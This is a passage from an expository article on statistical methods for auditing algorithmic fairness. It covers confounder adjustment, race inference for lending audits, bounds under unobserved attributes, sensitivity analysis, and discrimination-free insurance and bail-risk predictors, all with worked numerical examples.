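A straight line fitted to this feature has a slope of 0.022, the same as the regression coefficient above, so regressing out sex helps estimate one kind of effect. But the predictions now differ between a woman and a man who both smoke, because the insurer used their sex to compute the feature. A flexible model does worse. Although the feature is uncorrelated with sex, each of its four values belongs to only one sex, so the model can recover everyone's sex exactly and reproduce the original rates.

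Chaibub Neto (2020), in *Causality-aware counterfactual confounding adjustment for feature representations learned by deep models*, uses a more careful version for image classifiers. He regresses each feature from a neural network's last hidden layer on both the true label and the confounder, then subtracts only the confounder's estimated contribution. Because the label and the confounder are correlated, regressing on the confounder alone would also remove some of the signal.

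He tested the method on images of handwritten digits, where the label was whether the digit was 5 or more. In the training images, colour matched the label 98 percent of the time. In the test images, that share fell in steps to 10 percent. An unadjusted classifier got steadily worse, while the adjusted one stayed accurate. When the share stayed at 98 percent in the test images, adjustment reduced accuracy because colour was still a useful clue.

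Chaibub Neto's goal was a classifier that doesn't rely on colour, which is different from estimating the average outcome if someone set T to t. His problem has no treatment. The method also assumes a linear relationship between the features and the confounder, and he warns that some of the confounder's influence can remain if the relationship isn't linear.

### Testing whether predictions are deconfounded

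Chaibub Neto also describes a way to check whether such an adjustment has worked. If a classifier's predictions depend on the confounder only through the true label, predictions and confounder should be independent among cases with the same label. The auditor groups the test cases by true label and looks for an association between predictions and confounder within each group. In the digit experiments, the partial correlation between prediction and colour, given the label, was close to zero after adjustment and far from zero without it.

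*Statistical quantification of confounding bias in predictive modelling* (2021) calls this the *partial confounder test* and pairs it with a *full confounder test*. The null hypothesis of the full test is that predictions are independent of the true label given the confounder, which would mean that the confounder alone drives the model. If both tests reject their null hypotheses, the model would be using the confounder along with other information.

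The independences to look for depend on how the analyst adjusted for the confounder. *Causality-based tests to detect the influence of confounders* (2019) recommends drawing the causal graph that each adjustment method should produce and comparing the independences it implies with those in the data. Matching or weighting, for example, should make the confounder independent of the label.

A model can fail the test even when adjustment has worked. Suppose the insurer charges every smoker the adjusted rate of 0.200 and every non-smoker 0.184. Among customers who made a claim, 32 of 60 women smoke, compared with 4 of 52 men, so the women's average rate is 0.192 and the men's is 0.185. The rates depend on sex given the outcome, even though the formula averaged over sex correctly.

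This is because sex influences smoking, which legitimately affects the rate. The test suits cases like the digits, where the label produces the features and the confounder should not affect the prediction. The same condition is also a fairness criterion called equalized odds, but it does not check an estimate of E[O | do(T = t)].

Passing the test is also weak evidence when the sample is small or when the test detects only linear associations, as partial correlation does.

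### Dividing the confounding among covariates

An auditor who adjusts for several variables may want to know how much of the confounding comes from each. *ConfoundingSHAP* (Brockschmidt, Thies and colleagues, 2026) measures this with Shapley values, which SHAP also uses to divide credit for a prediction. For each subset S of the covariates, it defines the remaining bias as the gap between treated and untreated people after adjusting for S alone, minus the gap after adjusting for all the covariates. A covariate's share is the amount by which adding it reduces this bias, averaged over all the orders in which the covariates can be added.

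Suppose the unadjusted gap in scores is 10 points too large. Adjusting for sex alone leaves a bias of 3 points, adjusting for region alone leaves 8, and adjusting for both leaves none. Adjusting for sex removes 7 points if done first and 8 if done after region, so its share is the average, 7.5. Adjusting for region removes 2 points if done first and 3 if done after sex, so its share is 2.5. The shares always add up to the total bias, here 10 points.

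Exact calculation requires an estimate for every subset of covariates, or 131,072 estimates for 17 covariates. Brockschmidt and colleagues therefore sample subsets and use TabPFN, a pretrained model that can predict on a new table without retraining. In simulated data with 17 covariates, the five real confounders ranked highest in each of 10 runs. In a randomized HIV trial, the shares were close to zero, as they should be, and the method found the right variables after the researchers added artificial confounding. In a study of a heart procedure in intensive care, an illness severity score got a large share and the patient's ID number got almost none.

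An auditor could use these shares to decide which attributes are worth the effort and privacy risk of collecting. However, the method measures bias relative to adjustment for all the recorded covariates, so it leaves out anything unrecorded and assumes that the full set is valid to adjust for. A covariate can also have a share of zero because it increases the bias in some subsets and reduces it in others.

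The shares don't show which variables are causes, either. Brockschmidt and colleagues describe a case where one variable drives treatment, another drives the outcome, and a third is the common source of those two variables. The third can get a large share even though neither the treatment model nor the outcome model uses it. By the same logic, a postcode that is closely correlated with race could receive part of the share that would otherwise go to race, so a small share for race is not evidence that race matters little.

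## Unrecorded protected attributes and hidden confounders

The estimators above need data on each person's protected attribute (Z) and on every other confounder. Sometimes everyone knows that race matters but nobody recorded it, and the auditor can look for information about race elsewhere, such as in a census. At other times the data lack a confounder that nobody thought to measure, and the auditor must then ask how strong it would have to be to change her conclusion.

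### Inferring race from a surname and an address

The U.S. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) needs to know borrowers' race to check lenders for discrimination. But lenders outside the mortgage market, such as auto lenders, are generally not allowed to collect it, according to the CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity*, so the bureau infers race from other information.

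Its method builds on Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which starts with the racial mix of people who share the applicant's surname and updates it using the applicant's address:

P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(place | race)

Suppose 60 percent of people with an applicant's surname are white and 40 percent are Black. The applicant's neighbourhood is home to 1 in every 100,000 white Americans and 6 in every 100,000 Black Americans. Multiplying gives 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for white and 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 for Black, so the applicant has a 2.4 / (0.6 + 2.4) = 80 percent chance of being Black. Surname percentages like these come from a Census Bureau list of names that occur at least 100 times. The 2010 list has about 160,000 names, according to *Race and ethnicity data for first, middle, and surnames*.

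The multiplication is valid only if surname and address are independent among people of the same race. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) explains that Greengard and Gelman analysed the bias this assumption causes and proposed using joint counts of surnames and places from voter files instead.

*Trends in medical debt in the United States* reports a concordance statistic of 0.93 for BISG on Black borrowers. If we pick one Black borrower and one other borrower at random, BISG assigns the Black borrower the higher probability of being Black 93 percent of the time. But ranking people well doesn't guarantee a good estimate of a disparity. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) cites two studies of mortgage data in which inferred race tended to overstate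 the true disparity. Such estimates can have large financial consequences. The CFPB used BISG in the analysis behind a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank over auto loans.

### Adjusting for a noisy stand-in

Adjusting for inferred race usually removes only part of the confounding. Suppose a lender has 1,000 white and 1,000 Black applicants. An unbroken work history adds 5 points to anyone's score, and white applicants score 20 points more than Black applicants with the same history. Eighty percent of white applicants have an unbroken history, and 20 percent of Black applicants do. The average score is 61 with an unbroken history and 44 without, a gap of 17 points, of which 12 are due to confounding. Adjusting for true race would remove all 12 and give the correct effect of 5 points.

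Suppose the auditor has only a guess at each applicant's race. The guess is right for 80 percent of each racial group, whatever their work history or score.

| Applicants guessed to be white | Actually white | Actually Black | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbroken history | 640 | 40 | 63.8 |
| Broken history | 160 | 160 | 50.0 |

The gap is 13.8 points both here and among applicants guessed to be Black, so the adjusted gap is also 13.8. A guess that is right 80 percent of the time has removed only about a quarter of the confounding, because the two rows still have very different racial mixes. The adjusted gap would be 10.6 points with a guess that is right 90 percent of the time, and 8.2 with one that is right 95 percent of the time.

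Peña (2020), in *On the Monotonicity of a Nondifferentially Mismeasured Binary Confounder*, proves that adjusting for a guessed group gives a partly adjusted effect that lies between the unadjusted and true effects under two conditions. First, within each true group, the guess must be unrelated to treatment and outcome. Second, the same group must have the higher average outcome at both values of the treatment. An auditor can confirm the second condition if she sees that pattern in the guessed groups. Peña also generated 10,000 random versions of the causal model. The partly adjusted effect lay between the other two in 94 percent of them, but it was typically closer to the unadjusted effect.

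*A general condition for bias attenuation by a nondifferentially mismeasured confounder* (Zhang and Lee, 2024) extends the result to ordered confounders, such as age recorded in bands or income with random noise added for privacy. The extended result doesn't directly apply to unordered categories with more than two values, such as most codings of race.

BISG probably violates the first condition too. If a lender's model uses an applicant's postcode, or anything that depends on it, BISG's race prediction is related to the score even among applicants of the same race. The partly adjusted estimate could then be further from the truth than the unadjusted one.

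*Sensitivity analysis for bias due to a misclassfied confounding variable* (2019) points out that adjusting for the noisy version of a confounder is enough if decision-makers used that version to choose the treatment. For example, if a lender sent discount offers according to its software's guess at race, the guess would be the confounder to adjust for, even where it was wrong.

### Attributes scrambled on purpose

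If the auditor knows how often the recorded attribute is wrong, she can correct for the error on average. She can therefore adjust for attributes that were deliberately scrambled to protect people's privacy.

A standard way to scramble is randomised response. Each person's true group is reported with probability π, and otherwise the report names one of the other groups at random. With k groups, a privacy parameter ε sets the probability:

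π = e^ε / (k − 1 + e^ε)

With two groups and π = 0.8, e^ε is 4, so any given report is at most four times as likely for a member of one group as for a member of the other.

Suppose the guesses in the lender's example were scrambled reports with π = 0.8. Among applicants with an unbroken history, 680 are reported as white, with scores adding up to 43,400, and 320 are reported as Black, with scores adding up to 17,600. Each reported total mixes 80 percent of one group's true total with 20 percent of the other's. Solving the two equations gives

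- white applicants: (0.8 × 680 − 0.2 × 320) / 0.6 = 800 people, with scores adding up to (0.8 × 43,400 − 0.2 × 17,600) / 0.6 = 52,000
- Black applicants: 200 people, with scores adding up to 9,000

The averages are therefore 65 and 45, the true values. Doing the same for applicants with a broken history gives the correct adjusted gap of 5 points, even though nobody knows any applicant's race for certain.

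*Discrimination-Free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (Zhang, Liu and Shi, 2026, revised from a 2025 paper) applies this idea to machine-learning models. An insurer holds claims and permitted features, while a trusted third party holds the scrambled attributes and trains one model per group. Every record counts towards every group's model, so with two groups and π = 0.8, a record reported as female has a weight of 1.33 in the women's model and −0.33 in the men's. The third party then averages the models' predictions over the groups to get adjusted prices.

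Scrambling the protected attribute reduces accuracy. With two groups, the sampling error term in Zhang and colleagues' guarantee is proportional to 1/(2π − 1), which is 1.25 at π = 0.9, 1.67 at 0.8 and 2.5 at 0.7. Offsetting this increase takes about 1.6, 2.8 and 6.3 times as many records, respectively. In a simulation with 5,000 policyholders, the estimated costs for each sex became slightly less accurate when π fell from 0.9 to 0.8 and much less accurate when it fell to 0.7. Prediction error also rose with more scrambling in tests on 1,338 real health insurance records.

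If the third party doesn't know π, it can estimate π from people whose other features reveal their group with certainty. In the tests on real data, these estimates were too low, and Zhang and colleagues found that underestimating π does more harm than overestimating it. In the lender's example, if the auditor assumed 0.9 instead of 0.8, she would estimate average scores of 64 for white and 52 for Black applicants with an unbroken history. If she assumed 0.7, she would get 66 and −35.

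The correction relies on errors that are independent of everything except the true group. Deliberate scrambling guarantees this, but guesses from addresses do not.

An insurer may also know the attribute for only some customers. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *A Multi-Task Network Approach for Calculating Discrimination-Free Insurance Prices*, train a neural network that predicts claims for every group at once and also predicts the missing attributes. On artificial data, it was much more accurate than a network trained only on the complete records.

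### Bounds when nobody can link race to outcomes

Suppose an auditor has one data set with applicants' postcodes and loan decisions, and another, such as a census, with postcodes and race. She can't match individuals between them. Kallus and colleagues ask what she can learn about the gap in approval rates between groups. In each postcode, the share of applicants who are both white and approved must satisfy

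max(0, P(white) + P(approved) − 1) ≤ P(white and approved) ≤ min(P(white), P(approved))

For example, if 60 of the 100 applicants in a postcode are white and 80 of the 100 were approved, then between 40 and 60 white applicants were approved. Adding up these limits over postcodes gives the range of gaps that fit the data. This is called partial identification, because the data narrow down the answer without determining it.

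Suppose there are two postcodes with 100 applicants each. The lender approved 80 in the first and 60 in the second.

| Share of white applicants in the two postcodes | White approval rate | Black approval rate | White rate minus Black rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% and 5% | 75–85% | 55–65% | 10 to 30 points |
| 60% and 40% | 40–100% | 40–100% | −60 to 60 points |

In the first row, postcode is a good proxy for race, and the auditor can be sure that the lender approved white applicants more often. In the second row, she can't tell which group had the higher approval rate. More records would not help, because these limits already assume the shares are known exactly. Kallus and colleagues prove that the gap remains undetermined whenever the proxies leave some doubt about both race and decisions.

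A common way to get a single number is to assume that approval is unrelated to race within each postcode. This gives a gap of 18 points in the first row and 4 in the second. But it also assumes that the lender treated Black and white applicants from the same postcode alike on average, which is part of what the audit is meant to check. More detailed proxies, such as surname and postcode together, weaken the assumption but don't remove it.

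McCartan, Fisher and colleagues use surnames as an instrumental variable for race. They assume instead that surname is related to the outcome only through race and other recorded variables such as place. In a test on North Carolina's voter file, their method reduced the error in estimated racial differences in party registration by up to 84 percent. The assumption is easier to believe for party registration than for hiring, where an employer may react to the name itself.

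Kallus and colleagues tested their bounds on 14,903 mortgage applications for which the applicants' true race was known. Using county, income or both as proxies, they found ranges that contained the true gap but were wide enough to include zero. The data had no surnames, so this was not a test of BISG. The bounds were more useful for an algorithm that recommends doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, to 4,891 patients. The proxies included genetic variants closely related to both race and the right dose. They were enough to show that, among patients who needed a high dose, the algorithm was less likely to recommend one to Asian patients than to others. The comparison between Black and white patients remained unclear.

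An auditor can bound E[O | do(T = t)] in a similar way if the second data set also records T. The bounds then apply to each group's average outcome at T = t, which is a term in the adjustment formula.

### Confounders that nobody recorded

When a common cause is unrecorded, there may be no second data set that records it. Sensitivity analysis assumes a limit on the strength of any hidden confounder instead of assuming that there is none. The analyst computes the range of answers that the limit allows, then raises the limit until the range includes answers that would reverse the conclusion.

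In the invented X-ray example, portable scans had risk scores 0.10 higher than fixed ones after adjustment for age, but staff might also use portable scanners for sicker patients. Suppose serious illness raises the score by 0.20. If it were 30 percentage points more common among patients given portable scans than among patients of the same age given fixed ones, it would account for 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06 of the gap, leaving 0.04. A difference of 50 points would account for the whole gap, and hospital staff could probably judge whether a difference that large is plausible.

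In *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, Byun, Sam and colleagues (2024) apply a more general version to Paxlovid, an antiviral drug for COVID-19. They ask whether patients who would die without the drug were equally likely to receive it regardless of race. Nobody can observe this directly, because we don't know which treated patients would have died without it. Doctors may also have noticed signs of danger that are missing from the records.

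The method uses records from before the drug existed to estimate r, the risk of death for patients with given characteristics. It assumes that this risk stayed the same after the drug's release and that the patients who would die without the drug had the same mix of recorded characteristics in both periods. New variants or vaccination could have made these assumptions false.

Write p for the share of such patients who received the drug, a for the share among those who would die without it, and b for the share among the rest. Then

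p = r × a + (1 − r) × b

The records give p and r, but not a and b. The sensitivity model limits how far a and b can differ:

1/γ ≤ b/a ≤ γ

Here γ = 1 means that hidden signs of danger had no influence on treatment, so a = p. Substituting the two extreme values of b gives

p / (r + γ(1 − r)) ≤ a ≤ p / (r + (1 − r)/γ)

Suppose doctors gave the drug to 10 percent of patients in one group and 14 percent in another, and 2 percent of each group would die without it. The table shows the possible treatment rates among those who would die without it.

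| γ | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14% |
| 1.1 | 9.1–11.0% | 12.8–15.4% |
| 1.3 | 7.7–12.9% | 10.8–18.1% |

The ranges start to overlap at a γ of about 1.19. The first group must have the lower rate below that value, but the two rates could be equal above it.

Sometimes the bounds are useful without a limit. If 90 of 100 patients would die without treatment and doctors treated 50, at least 40 of the 90 must have been treated. But Byun and colleagues found that the bounds without a limit were useless for Paxlovid, because deaths from COVID-19 were much rarer than treatment.

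The data came from 18 million US patient records, 7 million of them from people with confirmed COVID-19, and the study covered outpatients who were eligible for the drug. Among patients who would die without the drug, Black patients were less likely to receive it than comparable white patients for γ up to 1.11, and less likely than Asian patients for γ up to 1.21.

To judge whether these values are large, the researchers treated diabetes as if it were hidden. Changing only a patient's diabetes status altered the predicted chance of treatment by a factor of at most 1.09. They conclude that a hidden confounder would have to be more influential than diabetes to explain the disparities.

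This is useful evidence, but the margin for the Black–white comparison is small. Several weaker confounders could together exceed 1.11, and another recorded characteristic might have given a higher benchmark than diabetes. The result for Black and Asian patients is more convincing.

### How far small errors move fairness measures

Many fairness measures depend on recorded outcomes, which bring further problems. Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, study three of them:

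- **Proxy labels.** The recorded outcome stands in for the one that matters, as when an employer uses performance reviews to measure the quality of employees.
- **Selection.** Some people are missing from the data, such as applicants whom a lender turned down.
- **Other policies.** The organisation's own decisions affect the outcome. For example, a lender that charges some borrowers a higher interest rate makes them more likely to default.

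They don't cover unrecorded protected attributes and refer readers to Kallus and colleagues instead. For each problem they do cover, they choose a measure of its size, such as the share of wrong labels. Software then searches all the causal models that fit the data and stay within a chosen limit on that measure, and finds the smallest and largest possible values of the fairness measure.

All 14 benchmark data sets they examined had at least one of these problems, and about 60 percent had all three. On the Adult data set, they trained a model to satisfy equalized odds, the criterion that compares people with the same real outcome. When they allowed for up to 5 percent of labels being wrong and up to 5 percent of the population being missing, the upper bound on the violation reached the largest value the measure can take.

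A 5 percent error rate can matter this much because, in the worst case, the errors fall where they change the result most. If only 4 percent of the people in a data set are women with a positive outcome, a 5 percent error rate could in principle affect every one of their labels. Real errors are unlikely to be this concentrated, so the result shows only that the data alone can't rule out that the model was unfair.

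Demographic parity was the most robust measure because it compares only the model's outputs (O) between groups, not real outcomes (Y). Measures that compare real outcomes among people who got the same prediction were the least robust.

The bounds can depend as much on the assumptions as on the data. Fawkes and colleagues reanalysed predictions of reoffending from the COMPAS data, where the recorded outcome misses people who reoffended but were not caught. When they assumed that labelling errors did not depend on a person's other characteristics, the range for the false negative rate shrank to a single value. They recommend starting with as few assumptions as possible, so that analysts can see the effect of each one they add.

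### Are wide bounds any use?

A regulator can at least act on a point estimate, but learns almost nothing from an auditor's report that a gap is somewhere between −60 and 60 points. Worse, a lender could benefit from keeping poor records, because the less it records, the wider the range and the harder it is to prove discrimination.

Kallus and colleagues reply that a wide range is an important warning about the data. A single number doesn't remove the doubt, because it depends on an assumption that the data can't confirm. In the two-postcode example, the estimate of 4 points looks precise, but the data would also fit a gap of 60 points in either direction.

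The reply seems right about what the data can establish, but that doesn't mean every value in the range deserves equal attention. For the gap to reach 60 points, the lender would have to approve every white applicant in both postcodes before approving any Black applicant, which an auditor might well consider unlikely. She should therefore report the full range first, then a narrower one with the assumption that produces it, so that a regulator who rejects the assumption can still use the full range.

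Asking a small sample of applicants for their race can also be better than arguing about assumptions. Having 10,000 applicants in each of the two postcodes instead of 100, with the same racial mix and approval rates, would leave the range just as wide. But asking 500 randomly chosen applicants for their race would estimate the gap to within about 8 points, if everyone answered truthfully. Scrambling the answers with π = 0.8 would widen that to about 13 points, still far narrower than 60. Where a lender may not collect this information itself, a trusted third party might be able to hold it.

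## Predictors built to remove the influence of protected attributes

The adjustment formula can also be used to build a model that predicts a real outcome Y, such as the number of claims. The treatment T is then the whole list of features that the law permits, such as a customer's smoking status, age and region. Insurers usually write this list as X.

### Three predictors of the same outcome

Lindholm and colleagues compare three predictors, which they call the best-estimate, unawareness and discrimination-free prices. Writing z for the protected attribute, they are

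- the full predictor, μ(x, z) = E[Y | x, z];
- the unaware predictor, μ(x) = E[Y | x];
- the adjusted predictor, h(x) = Σ_z μ(x, z) P(z).

The unaware predictor has no z in it, but, like the observed average that the adjustment formula corrects, it equals

μ(x) = Σ_z μ(x, z) P(z | x)

An insurer that charges this price in effect estimates each customer's sex from her smoking status and charges her accordingly, even if it has never recorded anyone's sex. The adjusted price replaces P(z | x) with P(z), which is the same for every customer. A customer's features can then change her price only through the full predictor.

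The difference is clearest for a feature that predicts the outcome only because it is correlated with the protected attribute. Lindholm and colleagues mention native language, which in some places is closely tied to race and has little direct effect on claims. Suppose an insurer's customers belong to two racial groups of equal size, with claim rates of 10 and 20 percent whatever language they speak. The group with more claims makes up 90 percent of the speakers of language A and 10 percent of the speakers of language B. The unaware price is 0.19 for speakers of A and 0.11 for speakers of B, while the adjusted price is 0.15 for both.

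Diabetes is a harder case because it raises health costs and is also more common in some ethnic groups. The adjusted price keeps the difference in cost between people with and without diabetes in the same ethnic group. It removes the part of the difference in the unaware price that arises because people with and without diabetes differ in ethnic mix.

Collecting more features makes the unaware price worse in this respect. The mean squared difference between the unaware and full prices is the average variance of the full price among customers with identical permitted features. If those features nearly determine a customer's sex, this variance is close to zero, and the insurer charges almost what it would if it used sex openly. A ban on using sex as an input therefore has much less effect when an insurer has enough other information about its customers.

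This matters in the European Union, where a 2004 directive prohibits insurers from charging prices that depend on sex. The directive distinguishes direct discrimination, which is easy to recognise because it means using sex as a rating factor, from indirect discrimination. Lindholm and colleagues describe indirect discrimination as the ability to infer a protected characteristic from permitted features, combined with a systematic disadvantage for the protected group. Their formula removes the inference, and they acknowledge that the law may not require this if there is no disadvantage. The directive also allows some apparently discriminatory practices that have a legitimate aim, and many countries outside the EU let insurers use sex.

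### When the adjusted price is an interventional expectation

Proposition 15 in Lindholm and colleagues' paper connects the adjusted price to causal inference. Suppose the protected attribute influences the permitted features and the claims, the permitted features influence the claims, and there are no hidden common causes. Then

E[Y | do(X = x)] = h(x)

The proof applies the truncated factorization used earlier for the three-arrow graph. The intervention sets every permitted feature at once, so it doesn't matter how those features influence one another.

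Lindholm and colleagues stress that defining or using the adjusted price does not require this graph. They define a price as free of indirect discrimination if it depends only on permitted features and equals the expected claim, given those features, in some hypothetical population where those features are independent of the protected attribute. The adjusted price meets both requirements by construction.

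For example, suppose stressful jobs make people more likely to smoke and also make them ill, and the insurer doesn't record jobs. The graph is wrong, and the difference of 0.016 between the adjusted prices for smokers and non-smokers is partly an effect of stress. The insurer couldn't tell a customer that quitting would reduce her expected claims by 0.016. But the price would still meet the definition, which requires only that it contain no estimate of her sex. Lindholm and colleagues make no causal claim about real insurance prices. They point out that motor insurers typically use more than 50 features, so drawing and checking a graph would be difficult.

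The definition depends on the full model having learned what sex contributes. Suppose the insurer's software penalises extra inputs so heavily that the fitted model does not use sex. Its "full" prices would be 0.229 for every smoker and 0.176 for every non-smoker. Averaging over sex would leave them unchanged, so the insurer would follow the procedure exactly and still get the unaware price.

### From unemployment offices to bail hearings

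Economists proposed the method before insurers adopted it. Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, wanted to eliminate the proxy effects of features like postcodes and credit scores, which predict well but are correlated with race. They also wanted to lose less accuracy than they would by banning these features.

Pope and Sydnor illustrated their method with data from the Worker Profiling and Reemployment Services system, a US programme that Congress created in 1993. According to Coffey Communications' *Worker Profiling and Reemployment Services Evaluation of State Worker Profiling Models* (2007), the system ranks unemployment insurance claimants by how likely they are to exhaust their benefits, so that states can refer them to help with finding work. Civil rights law forbids states to use a claimant's age, race or sex in the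 model. Lindholm and colleagues say that Pope and Sydnor's procedure is essentially the same as their own, but that it lacked a probabilistic justification and did not deal with the effect on an insurer's total income.

Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, applied the method to criminal justice. They reviewed eight risk-assessment tools used in policing, bail, sentencing and parole. All eight left out race and used criminal history, so they were unaware predictors as defined above. One partial exception was a sentencing tool that Pennsylvania was developing. Its designers left race and county out of the score but controlled for them when estimating the effects of the other factors, which is the first half of the adjustment.

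Yang and Dobbie explain the proxy effect with an invented population of 100 people, half of them Black. The outcome is failing to appear in court. If a linear regression includes only criminal history, a prior record adds 70.7 percentage points to the predicted risk. If it also includes race, a record adds 54.1 points and being Black adds 33.0. The difference of 16.6 points is the proxy effect. It equals the 33.0 points for race multiplied by about 0.50, because people with a record were about 50 percentage points more likely to be Black than people without one.

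Their solution, which they call the colorblinding-inputs algorithm, has two steps:

1. Fit the model with race and all the other inputs.
2. Predict each person's risk from the fitted model, but enter the average value of race for everyone.

In a linear regression without interactions, this gives exactly the adjusted predictor.

They also propose a "minorities-as-whites" algorithm, which fits the model on white defendants only and applies it to everyone. In Lindholm and colleagues' terms, this is an adjusted predictor that puts all the weight on one group.

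Yang and Dobbie tested the algorithms on 264,379 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013. The defendants were Black and white men whom judges had released before trial, and 15 percent of them missed a court date. Every input was correlated with race, so removing the correlated inputs would have left none. The table shows what would have happened if the city had released only the half of these defendants with the lowest predicted risk.

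| Predictor | Black share of those released | Missed a court date |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 63.6% | 8.35% |
| Unaware | 69.5% | 8.38% |
| Adjusted | 70.4% | 8.40% |
| Fitted on white defendants only | 70.3% | 8.42% |

Black men made up 76 percent of the sample. Yang and Dobbie estimate that, citywide, the adjusted predictor would have released about 3,500 more Black defendants than the unaware one and led to 76 more missed court dates. Because the release rate is fixed, the adjusted predictor would also have released about 3,500 fewer white defendants.

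Adjustment reduces accuracy very little, but it also adds little beyond leaving out race. Leaving out race raised the Black share by 5.9 points, and removing the proxy effects raised it by only another 0.9. At a release rate of 90 percent, the adjusted and unaware predictors were almost identical. Even the full model explained less than 5 percent of the variation in whether defendants appeared, so there was not much accuracy to lose. A stronger model with better proxies might show larger differences in both accuracy and the Black share.

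The data also leave out the men whom judges detained. If features predict missed court dates differently among these men, the results could differ in a city that changed its release policy.

### Interventional mixtures

Computer scientists reached the same formula while working on explanations of models. In *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022) started from the idea that removing a protected attribute should leave the influence of every other feature unchanged. In their example, a clerk sets a loan's interest rate using the applicant's salary and race. The clerk ignores postcode, which has a correlation of r with race. If all variables are standardised, a model trained on the clerk's decisions without race gives postcode a weight proportional to r. A bank that uses this model recreates redlining, the practice of refusing loans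 or charging more in certain neighbourhoods.

They call a full model averaged over some distribution of the protected attribute an *interventional mixture*. The adjusted predictor is the *marginal* interventional mixture, which uses the population distribution P(z). They prove that it preserves the combined influence of the permitted features under two measures of influence, one of which is based on SHAP. In the loan example, the adjusted predictor gives postcode a weight of zero.

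Grabowicz, Perello and Takatsu (2023), in *Learning from Discriminatory Training Data*, study how well a model trained on discriminatory decisions predicts the decisions that a fair process would have made. They assume that a fair decision is f(x) plus random noise, and that discrimination adds a term h(z). (This h is not the adjusted predictor.) The full model learns f(x) + h(z). Averaging it over any fixed distribution of z gives f(x), the fair part of the decision, plus a constant that is the same for everybody.

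This result holds only if discrimination is a separate term. Suppose a fair employer would add 10 points to any applicant's score for a degree, but the employers in the data added 10 points for white applicants and only 4 for Black applicants. With equal weights on the two groups, the adjusted model would add 7 points for everyone. It would treat the two groups alike but still undervalue degrees because of the discrimination in its training data.

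The 2023 paper also defines an *optimal* interventional mixture, which replaces the weights P(z) with the distribution over z that makes the averaged model fit the training data best, while keeping the full model fixed. The weights can also cover combinations of protected attributes, such as every combination of race and sex.

The researchers tested the method on three real data sets:

- COMPAS, with 7,214 people in Broward County, Florida, where the outcome is reoffending;
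- German Credit, with 1,000 people classified as creditworthy or not;
- CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, where the task is to recognise blond hair.

On German Credit, the optimal mixture had the highest accuracy and the smallest difference between groups in the rate of positive predictions. On COMPAS, it was among the most accurate methods, with a medium difference between groups. But on both data sets it performed much like a model that left out the protected attribute. The fair decisions for those data are unknown, so these tests can't show whether the mixture's predictions were closer to them.

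The true hair colours are known in the CelebA test, so predictions can be checked against them. The researchers selected 5,548 training photographs, balanced by sex and hair colour, and relabelled half of the blond men as not blond. They drew coloured boxes on each photograph to indicate the person's sex. To classify a new photograph, they ran the network once with each set of boxes and averaged the two outputs, so they didn't need to know the person's sex.

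A rough calculation shows why this should work. In the relabelled data, a blond woman has a 100 percent chance of being labelled blond and a blond man has a 50 percent chance. Averaging these with equal weights gives 75 percent for both, well above one half, so the model would classify both as blond. An unaware network that recognises men from their faces would give blond men about 50 percent.

The results fit this reasoning. The unaware network did badly, especially on blond men, while the mixture's errors were close to those of a network trained on the correct labels. The mixture also improved as the boxes widened, up to about 10 pixels. The network probably used narrow boxes less and relied partly on faces. The insurer's full model that ignores sex has the same problem, which suggests developers should check how much their full model uses the protected attribute before averaging over it.

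### What adjusted prices cost the insurer

The smoker data show who gains and loses from each predictor. The table assumes that each claim costs the insurer 1 and that there are no other costs.

| Predictor | Total income | Women's share of the bill | Average price, women | Average price, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 112 | 53.6% | 0.227 | 0.160 |
| Unaware | 112 | 47.8% | 0.203 | 0.180 |
| Adjusted | 110.77 | 45.7% | 0.192 | 0.185 |

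Women made 60 of the 112 claims, so they pay 53.6 percent of the bill under full prices. They pay a smaller share under the unaware price, but smokers, most of whom are women, still pay extra. The adjusted price removes that extra charge.

However, the adjusted prices raise only 110.77, which doesn't cover the 112 claims. This is because the formula treats sex and smoking as independent. If they were, about 70 women would smoke, but 133 do. Smoking also raises the claim rate by 0.020 more among women than among men, so the roughly 63 extra female smokers produce 63 × 0.020 ≈ 1.2 claims that the adjusted prices don't cover. If smoking had the same effect on both sexes, there would be no shortfall.

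Lindholm and colleagues suggest several repairs:

- *Add the same amount to every price.* Here it would be 0.002. If the adjusted prices bring in too much instead of too little, the insurer subtracts the same amount from everyone, which could make some prices negative.
- *Multiply every price by the same factor.* Here it would be 1.011.
- *Change the weights.* Giving women a weight of 48.3 percent instead of 44.8 percent produces prices of 0.202 for smokers and 0.186 for non-smokers, which bring in exactly 112.

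With more than two groups, many sets of weights would make total prices match total costs. The proposed choice is the set closest to the groups' actual population shares. This tends to add most to the prices of customers whose expected costs vary most with the protected attribute.

The insurer can use everyone's protected attributes to work out the total. Lindholm and colleagues argue that discrimination can occur only when the insurer divides the total among customers.

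Balancing the books still leaves the insurer open to adverse selection. Smokers cost the insurer 0.229 each on average but would pay 0.202, while non-smokers cost 0.176 and would pay 0.186. A competitor that charged the unaware price could attract all the non-smokers without using anyone's sex. The first insurer would be left with 157 smokers who make 36 claims and pay for about 32. Lindholm and colleagues mention this kind of adverse selection as a possible result of restricting what insurers may use, but they don't model the market. A regulator could prevent this form by requiring every insurer to adjust.

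Any price that ignores sex also makes some customers pay for others. In Lindholm and colleagues' example of an invented health insurer, women between 20 and 40 have costs related to childbirth, and 45 percent of customers are women. Under their equations, a 40-year-old man who doesn't smoke has expected costs of 0.163 but an adjusted price of 0.228. At 41, his price drops to 0.178, although his expected costs rise slightly. This happens because age is a permitted feature and affects women's costs, so the formula applies roughly half of that pattern to men. People will disagree about whether this shares the costs of childbirth fairly or is unfair to men, and the disagreement can't be settled mathematically.

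### The weights are a choice

Any fixed set of weights stops the price from depending on a guess at the customer's sex, as long as overlap holds in the groups that receive weight. The table shows five sets of weights for the smoker data.

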